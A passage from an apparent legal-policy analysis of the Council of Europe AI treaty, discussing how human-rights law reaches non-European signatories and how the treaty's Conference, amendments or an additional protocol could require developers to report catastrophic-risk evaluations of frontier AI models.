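The Strasbourg rulings carry less weight for six of the 21 signatories. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are not members of the Council of Europe and cannot be taken to its human rights court. The sixth, the EU, has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, although all its member states have. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives rights that correspond to those in the European Convention the same meaning and scope, so EU courts would normally follow the rulings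 on the right to life.

For the five states, the nearest equivalent is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which all of them have joined. It also protects the right to life, and General Comment 36 says that states should give people appropriate access to information on environmental hazards. But the UN Human Rights Committee cannot issue binding judgments as the European Court of Human Rights can, and governments disagree with it more freely. Uruguay also accepts the authority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The strongest legal argument for disclosure would therefore have the least force for the United States, where most frontier developers are based, even if it ratified the AI treaty.

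In April 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, encouraged member states to apply Chapters II to VI fully to private actors. If they did, regulators across Europe could reach the Oslo result in the same way. The Assembly cannot compel member states to do this, and its advice does not extend to governments outside the Council.

### How governments could settle the question

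The quickest solution is for the Conference of the Parties to issue recommendations on interpreting and applying the treaty, as Article 23(2)(c) allows. The Conference could state that the documentation in Article 16(2)(f) includes catastrophic-risk evaluations, and that oversight bodies should receive the most serious results before a release. In a second recommendation, it could explain when it is "appropriate" to warn other Parties under Article 25(2), and name a secure contact in each government.

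Recommendations are not legally binding. The commentary describes them as a possible joint expression of the Parties' opinion, which each Party should take into account in good faith (para. 132). They would still make it harder for a government to claim that it could not have been expected to ask for such tests. The Conference could also use its power over the format of the Article 24 reports to ask every Party how it learns about dangerous models. However, the Conference must first be set up, and it has up to twelve months after the treaty enters into force to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus.

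A formal amendment would bind every Party but would be slow. Under Article 28, any Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose one. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals it did not make itself, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text. The amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after every Party has told the Secretary General that it accepts, so a single Party could block a disclosure duty. All 46 member states sit on the Committee of Ministers, so governments that have not ratified the treaty would also have a say. Japan, as a non-member, would have no vote there even if it were a Party.

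The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor and technical changes, and expected governments to use protocols for major ones (para. 149). An additional protocol on frontier models could bind only the states that chose to join it, so a reluctant government could not stop the others from going ahead. The protocol could define the relevant tests, require developers to report dangerous results to a national authority before release, and set a deadline for warning other governments. It could also protect the technical details and require a short public notice once publication was safe.

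Such a protocol would do the most good if it included the countries where the leading developers work, but those governments may be the least willing to join. An agreement among states with few frontier developers would create a secure channel, but those states would have little information to share through it. They could still make disclosure a condition of selling a model in their markets, and share what they received.
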